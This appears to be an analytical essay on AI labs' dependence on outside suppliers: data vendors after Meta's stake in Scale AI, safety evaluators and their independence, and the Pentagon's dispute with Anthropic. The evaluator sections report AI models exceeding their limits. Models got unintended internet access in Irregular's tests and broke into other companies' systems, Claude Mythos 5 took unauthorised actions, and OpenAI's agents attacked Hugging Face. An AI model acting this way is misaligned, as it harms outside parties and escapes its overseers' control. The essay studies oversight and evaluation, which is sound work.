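Several competitors said they were getting the work. The head of Handshake, which recruits academics and other experts, said demand had "tripled overnight", and Labelbox's chief executive expected hundreds of millions of dollars in new revenue by year-end. Mercor reported a "huge influx" of demand, and the head of Turing said AI labs now considered neutrality essential. All four had an interest in convincing Scale's customers that everyone else was leaving. Surge AI was already bigger than Scale, with 2024 revenue of about $1 billion against Scale's $870 million, according to বং-সময় সংবাদ's *কীভাবে উত্থাপন এআই ইতিমধ্যে প্রতিদ্বন্দ্বী স্কেল এআই ছাড়িয়ে যাচ্ছে*, which cites The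 Information.

### Why the owner mattered when the product hadn't changed

To reassure Scale's customers, Lennon and Levinson (2025) promised in *What Meta’s Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors* that Meta would get no access to Scale's internal systems or to customers' confidential information. They said Wang would stay on Scale's board but take no part in customer projects, and that Scale's conflict-of-interest rules included recusal from sensitive matters.

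Google had no good way to check whether Scale kept these promises, and a leak could cost it far more than it paid Scale. Suppose a leak of its research plans would cost Google $5 billion, and Meta's stake raised the chance of a leak by four percentage points. The expected loss would be $200 million, as much as Google planned to pay Scale that year. On these assumptions, Scale might have lost Google's business even if it had offered to work for free and Meta had never seen a document.

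Meta's incentives also differed from an ordinary investor's. Suppose Google's plans were worth $500 million to Meta, and Scale would lose $300 million in value if anyone discovered the leak. Meta would bear 49% of that loss, or $147 million, and still gain $353 million overall. An investor with no AI models of its own would only lose money.

Labs accept a similar conflict of interest when they buy computing power from cloud companies that sell competing models, because computing power is scarce. Data suppliers were plentiful, so Google could leave Scale without slowing its research much.

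### What happened to Scale

On 16 July 2025 Scale cut about 200 employees, or 14% of its staff, and stopped using 500 contractors. Jason Droege, who had replaced Wang, blamed the cuts on hiring too fast and changes in demand. He also hoped to win back customers that had slowed their work with Scale, according to mako's *מטא השקיעה בה מיליארדים*.

Before the deal, Scale expected 2025 revenue of $2 billion. It told Forbes that it took in just under $1 billion, which was still more than in 2024 (*Inside Scale AI's Business After Meta's Bombshell $14 Billion Deal*, 2026). Google's exit explains only a small part of the shortfall, about $100 million if Google had already spent half of its planned $200 million by June. Other customers also cut back, but the forecast was probably too optimistic anyway.

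Scale's finance chief told CNBC (2025) that the data business had grown every month since the deal. That growth may have started from a low base, and the deal had extended Scale's work for Meta. Scale was also moving into custom AI applications for companies and governments. In May 2026 it won a $500 million Pentagon contract, up from $100 million the previous September (Gokmen, 2026, *Pentagon awards $500M contract to Meta-backed Scale AI*).

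Scale's work for frontier labs seems to have done less well. Mint's *Scale AI layoffs* reported another round of cuts in 2026, this time of dozens of people on the team that serves AI developers. Scale AI's home page, *Reliable AI Systems for Critical Decisions*, claims that 90% of the leading developers use Scale, but Meta is the only frontier developer among the customers it displays. Others may prefer not to appear there. In July 2026, a press release from Scale AI (2026) named Wang as chairman of Scale's board. As far as Meta's rivals knew, he was still at Meta, so the news is unlikely to have reassured them.

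### The suppliers in late 2026

Mercor has gained most visibly since then. According to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026), it raised $750 million in November 2026 at a valuation of $20 billion. That is twice its valuation in October 2025.

| Supplier | Latest reported revenue |
|---|---|
| Mercor | $2 billion a year, at its pace in June 2026 |
| Handshake | more than $1 billion a year, at its pace in early 2026 |
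| Scale AI | just under $1 billion in 2025, with more than $1 billion projected for 2026 |
| Surge AI | about $1 billion in 2024 |
| Micro1 | $500 million a year, at its pace in summer 2026 |

The Handshake and Micro1 figures come from Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch. Some figures in the table cover a full year and others multiply a recent month by 12, so the table isn't a ranking. Mercor's actual revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026).

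Most of this money goes to the workers. Mercor kept about 33 cents of each dollar in the second quarter of 2026, up from 27 cents in 2025. A lab that hired the same experts at the same pay could save at most 33 cents per dollar, and would have to recruit, pay and check them itself. Mercor expects to keep 46 cents next year and 56 cents by 2030. If it does this by charging more for the same work, labs will have a stronger reason to hire directly.

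Mercor also depends heavily on a few buyers, since AI model developers provided 91% of its revenue in the first half of the year. It expects their share to fall below a third by 2030 as it sells more to start-ups and large companies in other industries.

### One breach, several customers

Labs that moved from Scale to Mercor escaped Meta's influence but took on the risk of a security breach at Mercor. In late March 2026 hackers broke into Mercor's systems in an attack linked to LiteLLM, a free tool that developers use to connect their software to AI models. A hacking group published samples of data it claimed to have stolen. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, and other major labs reconsidered theirs, according to WIRED reporting cited in Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor*.

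OpenAI and Anthropic remained customers, and Mercor's own investigation found "very limited" effects on customer and contractor data, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. Meta still hadn't resumed its work with Mercor in July. Leaving may have been easier for Meta than for the other two, because it owned almost half of Scale and could send more work there. OpenAI had moved away from Scale and relied more on Mercor.

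Mercor kept growing after the breach, doubling its annualised revenue in the four months to July. A supplier can repair its security and let customers inspect the work, but Scale could do little to resolve concerns about its ownership, because Meta would still have a reason to want its rivals' secrets.

Several suppliers can also fail together if they use the same software. In October 2026, attackers distributed another malicious version of LiteLLM, which users downloaded about 49,000 times, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). A lab whose three data suppliers all run LiteLLM could have to stop work with all of them in the same week.

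### Making data in-house

A lab can keep its secrets from suppliers by employing its own experts. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, told Reuters in 2025 that many labs wanted to do this, though his company sells technology for recruiting such experts. A lab could keep the most sensitive projects in-house and send routine work outside, so that a dispute with a supplier would not stop all its work.

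In April 2026 Meta also began collecting detailed records of its ordinary employees' activity at work to improve its models. It paused the programme in June after employees' data became visible across the company, according to TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project* (2026). International Business Times UK's *'Watching Really Smart People'* (2026) also described a backlash from staff. In-house data can leak too, and a company may find it harder to calm its own engineers than to replace a contractor.

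Models can produce some of the data themselves, and this works best when a computer can check the answer. Suppose a model solves a programming problem in one attempt out of ten, and each attempt costs $0.05. If the lab runs every attempt through automatic tests and keeps the solutions that pass, each one costs $0.50 on average, while an expert might charge $100. No such test exists for whether a legal memo gives good advice, so the lab still needs lawyers to judge the memos, or at least to write the marking scheme.

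Suppliers are also moving into these alternatives. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reported that Mercor had bought a start-up that builds practice environments. Micro1 generates some data automatically and can sell the same set to several customers, keeping 80–90% of the price. Ready-made data are a useful fallback for a lab in a dispute because it can buy them immediately without revealing its plans, but its competitors can buy them too. Critics say such sales have helped Chinese developers catch up with American ones. Micro1's founder says his company doesn't sell to Chinese developers.

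### Content that has only one owner

A lab can replace the lawyers who write its legal questions, but only the owner can license the last 20 years of a newspaper or a large internet forum. Without a license, the lab must either do without the archive or use it without permission, and the value of the second option depends on how courts rule.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit by book authors, Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that Anthropic could train its models on books without the authors' permission, and that it could buy printed copies and scan them for this purpose. But he found that it had no right to build a permanent library of books from pirate websites.

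The first part of the ruling gave labs a cheap outside option. If a used book costs $10 and scanning costs another $5, a lab that needs only the text has no reason to pay a publisher $50 for a licence. The second part strengthened the authors' own outside option, which was to seek damages in court. American law normally allows damages of $750 to $150,000 for each work, and the case covered about 480,000 books, so Anthropic could have owed between $360 million and $72 billion. It settled that September for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book.

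The used-book option doesn't help with a forum, because no shop sells copies and a lab wants the new posts as well as the old ones. Google reportedly agreed in 2024 to pay Reddit about $60 million a year for access. Suppose a forum's archive is worth 100 to a lab, and licensing it costs the owner nothing. If they split the gain equally, the price is 50. If the lab could copy the archive without permission and expected to lose only 20 in damages and legal fees, it would pay no more than 20 for a licence. If it expected to lose 70, it would be better off paying the 50.

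Raising the expected penalty from 20 to 50 therefore raises the price of a licence, but increases beyond 50 have no further effect on the price. The owner still earns nothing without a deal, and a lab that finds the price too high can do without the archive.

Neither side can be sure what the penalty would be. Two days after Alsup's ruling, another judge in the same federal district ruled for Meta in a similar case but said that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. A lab that fears losing in court may buy a licence, and an owner with the same fear may accept a lower price.

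### Contract terms that keep exit cheap

A lab has more control over ordinary data work because it can write the contract before it tells the supplier anything. The contract should give the lab ownership of the instructions and quality records as well as the finished data. The supplier should deliver these regularly in a format that other companies can read, since a supplier that has just lost the business has little reason to help.

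The lab should also pay a second supplier to repeat some of the first supplier's tasks. If it spends $200 million a year with the first and pays the second the same rates to repeat 5% of the tasks, the overlap costs $10 million a year. The overlap would show a difference between the suppliers, like the one over short answers, before the lab moved the rest of the work. The lab can limit the extra risk of leaks by repeating only tasks that reveal little about its plans.

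A change-of-control clause lets a customer leave if its supplier gets a new owner. Many such clauses apply only when someone buys more than half of the voting shares, so they wouldn't have covered Meta's 49% non-voting stake. A lab would be better protected by a clause that applies when a competitor buys, say, 10% of any kind of shares, gets a board seat or hires the chief executive. The clause should let the lab stop sending work immediately, and require the supplier to delete confidential material and help the lab move to another supplier at existing prices.

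Even a good clause can't stop people from taking what they know to a competitor. Wang took about ten employees with him to Meta, and California, where Scale is based, doesn't enforce most noncompete agreements. The lab can reduce the damage by dividing a sensitive project among suppliers so that none learns its full purpose.

Suppliers will want something in return for these rights, partly because their workers may leave if they have no work between projects. After the Meta deal, some of Scale's contractors left because of pay cuts and a shortage of work, according to Business Insider's *Pay cuts, poaching, and pivoting*. A lab could guarantee a few months of minimum work, as it might for computing capacity. The guarantee could end if a competitor buys into the supplier, so that the lab doesn't have to keep paying a company its rival partly owns.

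## Safety evaluators and auditors: when the power to replace a supplier is a danger

Regulators, customers and the public use an external evaluator's report to judge whether a model is safe, whereas few people outside Google and Scale AI had a stake in Google's decision to leave Scale. The developer that arranges the evaluation may prefer a report that lets it release the model on time. If it can easily replace its evaluator, it can do so because it dislikes the findings as well as because the work was careless.

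### Who tests whom, and who pays

Evaluators specialise. METR, a non-profit, measures how much work models can do on their own and reviews developers' risk assessments. Apollo Research looks for models that covertly work against their developers, and SecureBio studies biological risks. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, tests how well models can attack computer systems. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named METR, Apollo, Pattern Labs and the American and British government institutes as testers of its o3 model.

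The same few evaluators serve most of the large developers. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners. It takes no payment for assessing risks, but it accepts access to models and free use of them. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and payment never depends on the result.

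OpenAI also published extracts from its contracts, which refer to the evaluator as "Supplier". An evaluator needed OpenAI's written approval to publish its research, and its findings on unreleased models counted as OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI said it reviewed reports for confidentiality and accuracy. But the contract terms were confidential too, so an evaluator that couldn't publish might not have been free to explain why.

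Developers do much of their testing in-house, where their staff have the best access, and outsiders often can't repeat it. When OpenAI estimated how dangerous its downloadable gpt-oss models could become if someone retrained them for harm, it asked outside experts to review its methods, because few organisations could run such large experiments. Since much outside testing is voluntary, a developer that finds an outside evaluator difficult may be able to go without one.

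Governments can test models without being paid by a developer. Britain's AI Security Institute runs its own cybersecurity tests, and the US has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both institutions still need developers to give them unreleased models, usually under voluntary agreements like those described in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025).

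A developer could also buy its evaluator. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Goodfire reportedly refused and now assesses models inside OpenAI. The closest example of a completed purchase is Meta's 49% stake in Scale AI. The US institute had chosen Scale as its first approved outside evaluator four months before that deal.

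### One fault at Irregular, four developers

In May 2026 a fault in Irregular's test environment gave AI models internet access they weren't supposed to have, and some of them got into other companies' real systems. Irregular told the developers in late July, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic disclosed its incidents on 30 July and OpenAI on 4 August. Meta followed on 5 August and blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (Hamit, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*). Google didn't confirm that its Gemini model was involved until mid-September.

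Irregular later confirmed that all four cases came from the same issue, although at first several developers seemed to have lost control of their models separately. Irregular is small for a company with such customers. The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* reports that the company has roughly 45 employees and has raised about $80 million from venture capital firms.

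When developers share an evaluator, a fault in its work affects all of them at once. Suppose each evaluator independently has a 5% chance of a serious fault in any year. If four developers use four different evaluators, the chance that all four are affected in the same year is less than one in 100,000. If they share one evaluator, the chance is 5%. The average number of developers affected is the same in both cases, and a shared evaluator has to fix the fault only once. But four developers affected at once may also look for a replacement at the same time, and the other evaluators won't have enough staff for them all.

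Developers also had trouble learning about each other's problems. On 7 August, Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Irregular wouldn't say whether other clients were affected. It may have owed those clients confidentiality. A developer's contract could require the evaluator to warn every client of a shared fault within a few days, without naming the client where it first appeared.

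Anthropic stopped all external cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models for "several weeks", according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. It also briefly stopped internal tests. By 31 August it had resumed external tests with new safeguards, including software that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that outside testers must now use better-protected environments without internet access, check those environments for weaknesses beforehand and monitor tests continuously.

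The pause suggests that Anthropic had no replacement it trusted to start immediately, but this may not have been for lack of skilled evaluators. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Britain's institute had just reported that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in one of the institute's own tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access for that test. Moving the work from Irregular to the institute therefore wouldn't have reassured Anthropic much.

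Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said the company had fixed the fault and was still working with AI developers. Those developers may have been satisfied with the fix, or they may have had no other evaluator to use. Anthropic's new conditions should make tests safer, but they also make entering the market more expensive for new evaluators.

### How the threat of dismissal changes a report

Suppose an evaluator makes a profit of $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the work for five years. If the evaluator reports a serious danger, the developer has a 60% chance of dropping it as a supplier, so reporting costs the evaluator $6 million on average. If it stays silent, there is a 10% chance that the danger will become public and the evaluator will lose other business worth $30 million, so silence costs only $3 million on average. If the chance of being dropped were 20%,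 reporting would cost $2 million on average, and the evaluator would lose less by reporting the danger than by staying silent.

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer is in a similar position if it depends on that developer for access. METR doesn't need Anthropic's fees, but it can't study Anthropic's unreleased models without permission. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR can't be a real check because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR has also acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies.

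METR has nevertheless published criticism of Anthropic. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim. METR (2026) published its original and updated reviews, with an appendix explaining the differences. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR much more access. That is encouraging, but one case can't show how developers usually react, and outsiders may never hear about an evaluator that a developer quietly stopped inviting.

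The best evidence on this conflict comes from a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Under the existing rules, each plant chose and paid a private auditor to measure its pollution. The researchers kept this arrangement for 240 plants and changed it for the other 233.

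In the second group, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random. The auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, set high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, and in the second year the auditors' pay also depended on accuracy.

Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the tiny solid particles in smoke, but when the engineers checked, 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from having better auditors. Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard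 deviations, mostly because of reductions by the worst polluters.

The researchers introduced several changes together, so the experiment doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve on its own. Repeat measurements may have been essential, and they are harder to do for AI models than for smoke emissions. An engineer can measure the same chimney again, but two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model would deceive its developer. A second team could still rerun a random sample of the tests and check that the first team reported the results correctly.

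### What happened after Arthur Andersen collapsed

Having many clients should make an auditor less afraid of losing one, but the staff who serve a large client may still depend on it. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, well under 1% of its worldwide revenue, yet it approved accounts that concealed Enron's debts. More than half of the $52 million was for services other than auditing, and the partners who worked for Enron depended on it far more than the firm did. An AI evaluator with ten customers could have the same problem if one team's jobs depended on a single developer.

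Andersen collapsed in 2002 after it was convicted of obstructing justice, a conviction the Supreme Court later overturned. Most of its clients moved to the four remaining big audit firms. In 2008 the GAO found that those four audited 98% of American public companies with annual revenue above $1 billion, and that 82% of the large companies it surveyed thought they had three or fewer firms to choose from. An auditor can't check its own consulting work, so a company that buys consulting from one of the big firms loses it as a possible auditor.

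Governments also find it harder to punish an audit firm when so few are left. In 2005 KPMG admitted selling fraudulent tax shelters. American prosecutors agreed not to take it to trial if it paid $456 million and changed its behaviour. Many observers thought the prosecutors wanted to avoid reducing the four big audit firms to three. Closing METR or Irregular after a serious failure would probably be just as difficult.

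The GAO didn't think the concentration called for immediate action. But replacing an incompetent auditor requires another one with enough staff, and when a market has few auditors, all of them can be hard to discipline.

### What developers have promised

In the new form of outside evaluation, evaluators work inside the developer. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model misses dangers that arise earlier. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give such evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

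Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR was the first evaluator to get employee-level access. Anthropic wants evaluators that have relevant expertise, own none of its shares and don't depend on it financially. It can't veto METR's findings, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, and it gives other evaluators less access and weaker publication rights.

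OpenAI named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in November. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), critics said the arrangement fell short of Altman's promise, partly because assessors couldn't read internal chat and could speak freely only to employees OpenAI had approved. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to others and that it expected to deepen the relationships. Transluce acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

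| Evaluator and developer | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | six staff, roughly the same systems as Anthropic's risk teams | narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | one chapter of a risk report | needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI | six staff for four months | redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
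| Transluce at OpenAI | six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests | redactions, and no results on models used only inside OpenAI |

Because these pilots are short, OpenAI could drop an evaluator by declining to arrange another pilot. Transluce starts work in December and hopes to return for a fuller assessment in early 2027, but it and OpenAI haven't settled the details. OpenAI will therefore probably see Transluce's findings shortly before deciding how much access to give it next time. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one useful protection, an evaluator's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

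Accenture, the other embedded evaluator Anthropic chose, has a more familiar conflict of interest. Faculty, the consulting company's AI business, will lead the work. Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, so it could lose business if its report damaged sales of Claude. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators opposed such ties in an open letter.

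In the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, leading developers committed to using independent external auditors, but they still choose who reviews them. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI presents its November agreements as part of fulfilling the accord.

California has considered stricter rules. One bill, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits. The attorney general could have removed a bad certifier, but developers would still have chosen among the approved ones, giving certifiers a reason to be lenient. Another, AB 1405, would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct. Neither became law that year. California did pass SB 53, which makes large developers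 disclose how far they used outside evaluators but doesn't require them to hire any.

American financial rules deal with dismissal more directly. Since the Enron scandal, a committee of independent directors has had to hire, pay and oversee a listed company's auditor. The company must announce a change of auditor within four business days and disclose any serious disagreements with the old one. An AI developer could adopt both rules immediately. OpenAI lets Transluce take disputes to the safety committee of OpenAI's foundation, which will also receive the unredacted report. However, OpenAI decides what access Transluce gets.

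### Taking the choice away from the developer

An outside body could assign evaluators, as the researchers did in Gujarat. This would stop the developer from shopping around, but the body might choose badly, and a biosecurity group can't replace a team that looks for deceptive models. Developers would also worry about security, because embedded evaluators see unreleased models and confidential research. OpenAI can now reject Transluce staff over security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. These concerns have some basis, since METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models. A reasonable compromise would let developers object for security reasons but have someone else decide whether the objection was valid.

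The idea also has a discouraging history. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign credit-rating agencies to certain new securities, because the banks selling them were choosing and paying the agencies. The final law required a study first, and regulators never introduced the system.

Developers could instead pay into a common fund. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly but says pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). A levy of only 0.1% on Anthropic's computing bill, at its pace in the first half of 2026, would raise about $18 million a year, enough for 36 evaluators at $500,000 each. But developers might jointly control the fund, and they would all have a reason to keep its budget small. A fund also wouldn't address access, which METR depends on.

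A fixed term would let an evaluator publish bad news without losing its position the next month. But if the term is renewable, the evaluator has to worry about the developer's opinion again as the term ends. A single three-year term avoids this but can leave the developer with a poor evaluator for years. After the fault at Irregular, developers needed to be able to stop the tests immediately. The contract could let them suspend unsafe work at once while an outside panel decided whether to end the appointment.

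Mandatory rotation limits how friendly an auditor and its client can become. The European Union generally makes listed companies change audit firms after ten years, although member countries can allow longer. But each new auditor has to learn the business from scratch. Cameran and colleagues (2015), who studied mandatory rotation in Italy, found that the quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years after a change. An AI evaluator might need months to understand a developer's training systems, and the developer could have replaced those systems by then. Each rotation also gives confidential information to another organisation. Rotating a few of the evaluator's staff each year would lose less knowledge but do less to protect independence.

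Stronger publication rights would make it harder for a developer to hide a bad report by changing evaluators. Developers object that reports could reveal trade secrets or help someone misuse a model. CNA reports that disputes over what counts as intellectual property have been a major obstacle in negotiations, because the disputed information may also be relevant to a model's risks. If evaluators could publish everything, developers would probably show them less. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is a sensible compromise, since METR can tell readers that it disagrees with a redaction without revealing the missing text.

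Public institutes are the most promising source of independent evaluators, because they don't need a developer's money. They could also repeat some of the private evaluators' tests, as the engineers did in Gujarat. But their funding and priorities can change with the government, and officials who want to attract AI companies may not want to upset them. While access is voluntary, a developer can also refuse to provide its next model. The accident in the British tests shows that public institutes can make mistakes too.

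Publishing every appointment, refusal of access and dismissal is the best place to start, because it requires no new evaluators and reveals few secrets. Limiting evaluators to a single term and giving someone outside the company control over their dismissal would go further. Assigning evaluators at random will be more useful when each speciality has several competent ones.

### Whether there are enough evaluators

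Nobody has a reliable count of people qualified to do this work. A documentary's estimate, repeated by Tom's Guide, that fewer than 200 people work specifically on AI safety is almost certainly too low. Britain's institute said in 2025 that it had more than 100 technical staff, though not all of them would be suitable auditors.

METR and Apollo are using teams of six. If OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI each needed four teams of that size, covering deceptive behaviour, cybersecurity, biology and the developer's own safety procedures, they would need roughly 120 people in total. The existing evaluators and public institutes could probably supply that many, though they would have little time for anything else. Keeping a replacement ready for each team would raise the number to 240, and people with commercial ties to the developers would still have to be excluded.

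Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that such a team would spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. If each team needed 12 people, the five developers would need 240 people without replacements and 480 with them. That is probably more than the market can supply today.

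AI agents can do some of the reading, but they aren't yet a dependable substitute for people. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers had six days on site to investigate and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, later said the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

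METR already looks pivotal. It is the only evaluator known to have employee-like access at any developer, and OpenAI is also relying on it for two assessments. This gives METR some protection, because a developer that dismissed it would struggle to find an equally respected replacement. But if a security breach forced METR to stop work, both developers would lose an important check at once.

A shortage of evaluators can also weaken rules that require outside testing. Under the European Union's voluntary 2025 code of practice for advanced AI, developers should use qualified independent evaluators for the riskiest models, unless they search early and still can't find any.

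## The Pentagon and Anthropic: a government with few approved suppliers

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over what the military could do with Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic wanted to exclude two uses. The Pentagon had few alternatives ready for classified work, but unlike ordinary buyers, it could tell other companies to stop dealing with the supplier it was leaving.

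### What depended on Claude

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through Anthropic's partners. That July it signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million over two years. It signed agreements of the same size with Google, OpenAI and xAI that summer, so it had four frontier developers under contract.

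On classified networks, however, Claude was the only frontier model the military was using, according to news reports in February 2026. Anthropic says it was the first frontier developer to put models on those networks, in June 2024. Microsoft had approval to offer OpenAI's models on its classified clouds, but an approved model is a poor substitute until someone has built it into the software that people use. Contractors had already done this with Claude. They reportedly included Palantir, whose Maven system helps commanders identify targets.

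The Pentagon's security agency took 18 months to vet Anthropic for the clearance needed to support top-secret projects. A newcomer could start sooner by working through a cloud company or contractor that already has clearance. The cloud company and the Pentagon then test each new model before approving it. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth set a target for the Pentagon to be using the latest models within 30 days of their public release, which is too little time to vet a new company.

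Clearance is therefore a switching cost that the government imposes on itself. It can clear several suppliers before it needs them, but a company with no promise of orders has little reason to spend 18 months being vetted.

### The two limits

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for AI tools. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to let it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its terms for the Pentagon had always included both restrictions, though they permitted offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. On 9 January Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract, which must have made it harder to exempt one supplier.

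The government argues that elected leaders and the officers who answer to them should decide how the military uses its tools, within the law. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes a post by Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, saying that operational control belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company". A commander can't stop during an operation to ask whether a task counts as autonomous warfare under a supplier's contract. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them for permission to make an exception. If every supplier wrote its own limits, the military would also have to keep track of which model it could use for which job.

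Anthropic argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that mistakes could have grave consequences. It also thought existing law didn't address the new kinds of surveillance AI had made possible, so a promise to obey the law would protect Americans less than it used to. On this view, the developer knows best where its model fails, and it may decline to sell a product for a particular purpose as long as the customer can buy elsewhere. Dario Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

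Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that operate without human involvement, according to WFMD. If so, the limits would have restricted the Pentagon very little, but Anthropic was also risking a great deal to prevent uses nobody said they planned. The two sides still disagreed about who should decide what was allowed if the plans or the law changed.

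### From deadline to designation

On 24 February Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. He threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's affiliates and other agencies. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private production for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. The second threat weakened his claim about other vendors, since a buyer with a good replacement doesn't need to force its current supplier to keep selling.

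Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal letter that followed was narrower. *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) told customers that the letter covered Claude only when they used it directly in Pentagon contracts.

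The talks continued after Hegseth signed the designation. The next day, 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract: "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon apparently still preferred a deal to its alternatives. Lin thought the email was hard to reconcile with Michael's claim, two days earlier, that Anthropic was hostile and an unacceptable risk.

### Why both sides could walk away

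The Pentagon could walk away partly because Claude would keep working after the talks failed. Anthropic can't change or switch off a model once it is on the Pentagon's systems, and it can't see the military's prompts, so it had only the contract to enforce its two limits. The Pentagon therefore had a high disagreement payoff, even though its outside option would take months to prepare. It risked losing access to new versions of Claude, but it could manage without them for six months. Its position would have been much weaker if Claude had run on Anthropic's own computers. The military used Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, according to CNBC reporting cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

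Anthropic could afford to refuse because the contract was small. It was worth at most $100 million a year, while the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. At that rate, the contract would have been at most about 0.3% of annual revenue.

The penalty was potentially much larger than the contract. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers had contacted the company, worried about being associated with it. A $3 billion loss would equal 30 years of payments at the contract's maximum rate.

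Suppose a contract earns a supplier 20, but accepting the buyer's terms would cost it 30 in lost staff, reputation or principle. The supplier refuses. If the buyer can also destroy other business worth 50 to the supplier, refusing costs 70 in total, and the supplier gives in. It will still refuse if it thinks the penalty has less than a one-in-five chance of surviving in court, because refusing then costs less than 30 on average.

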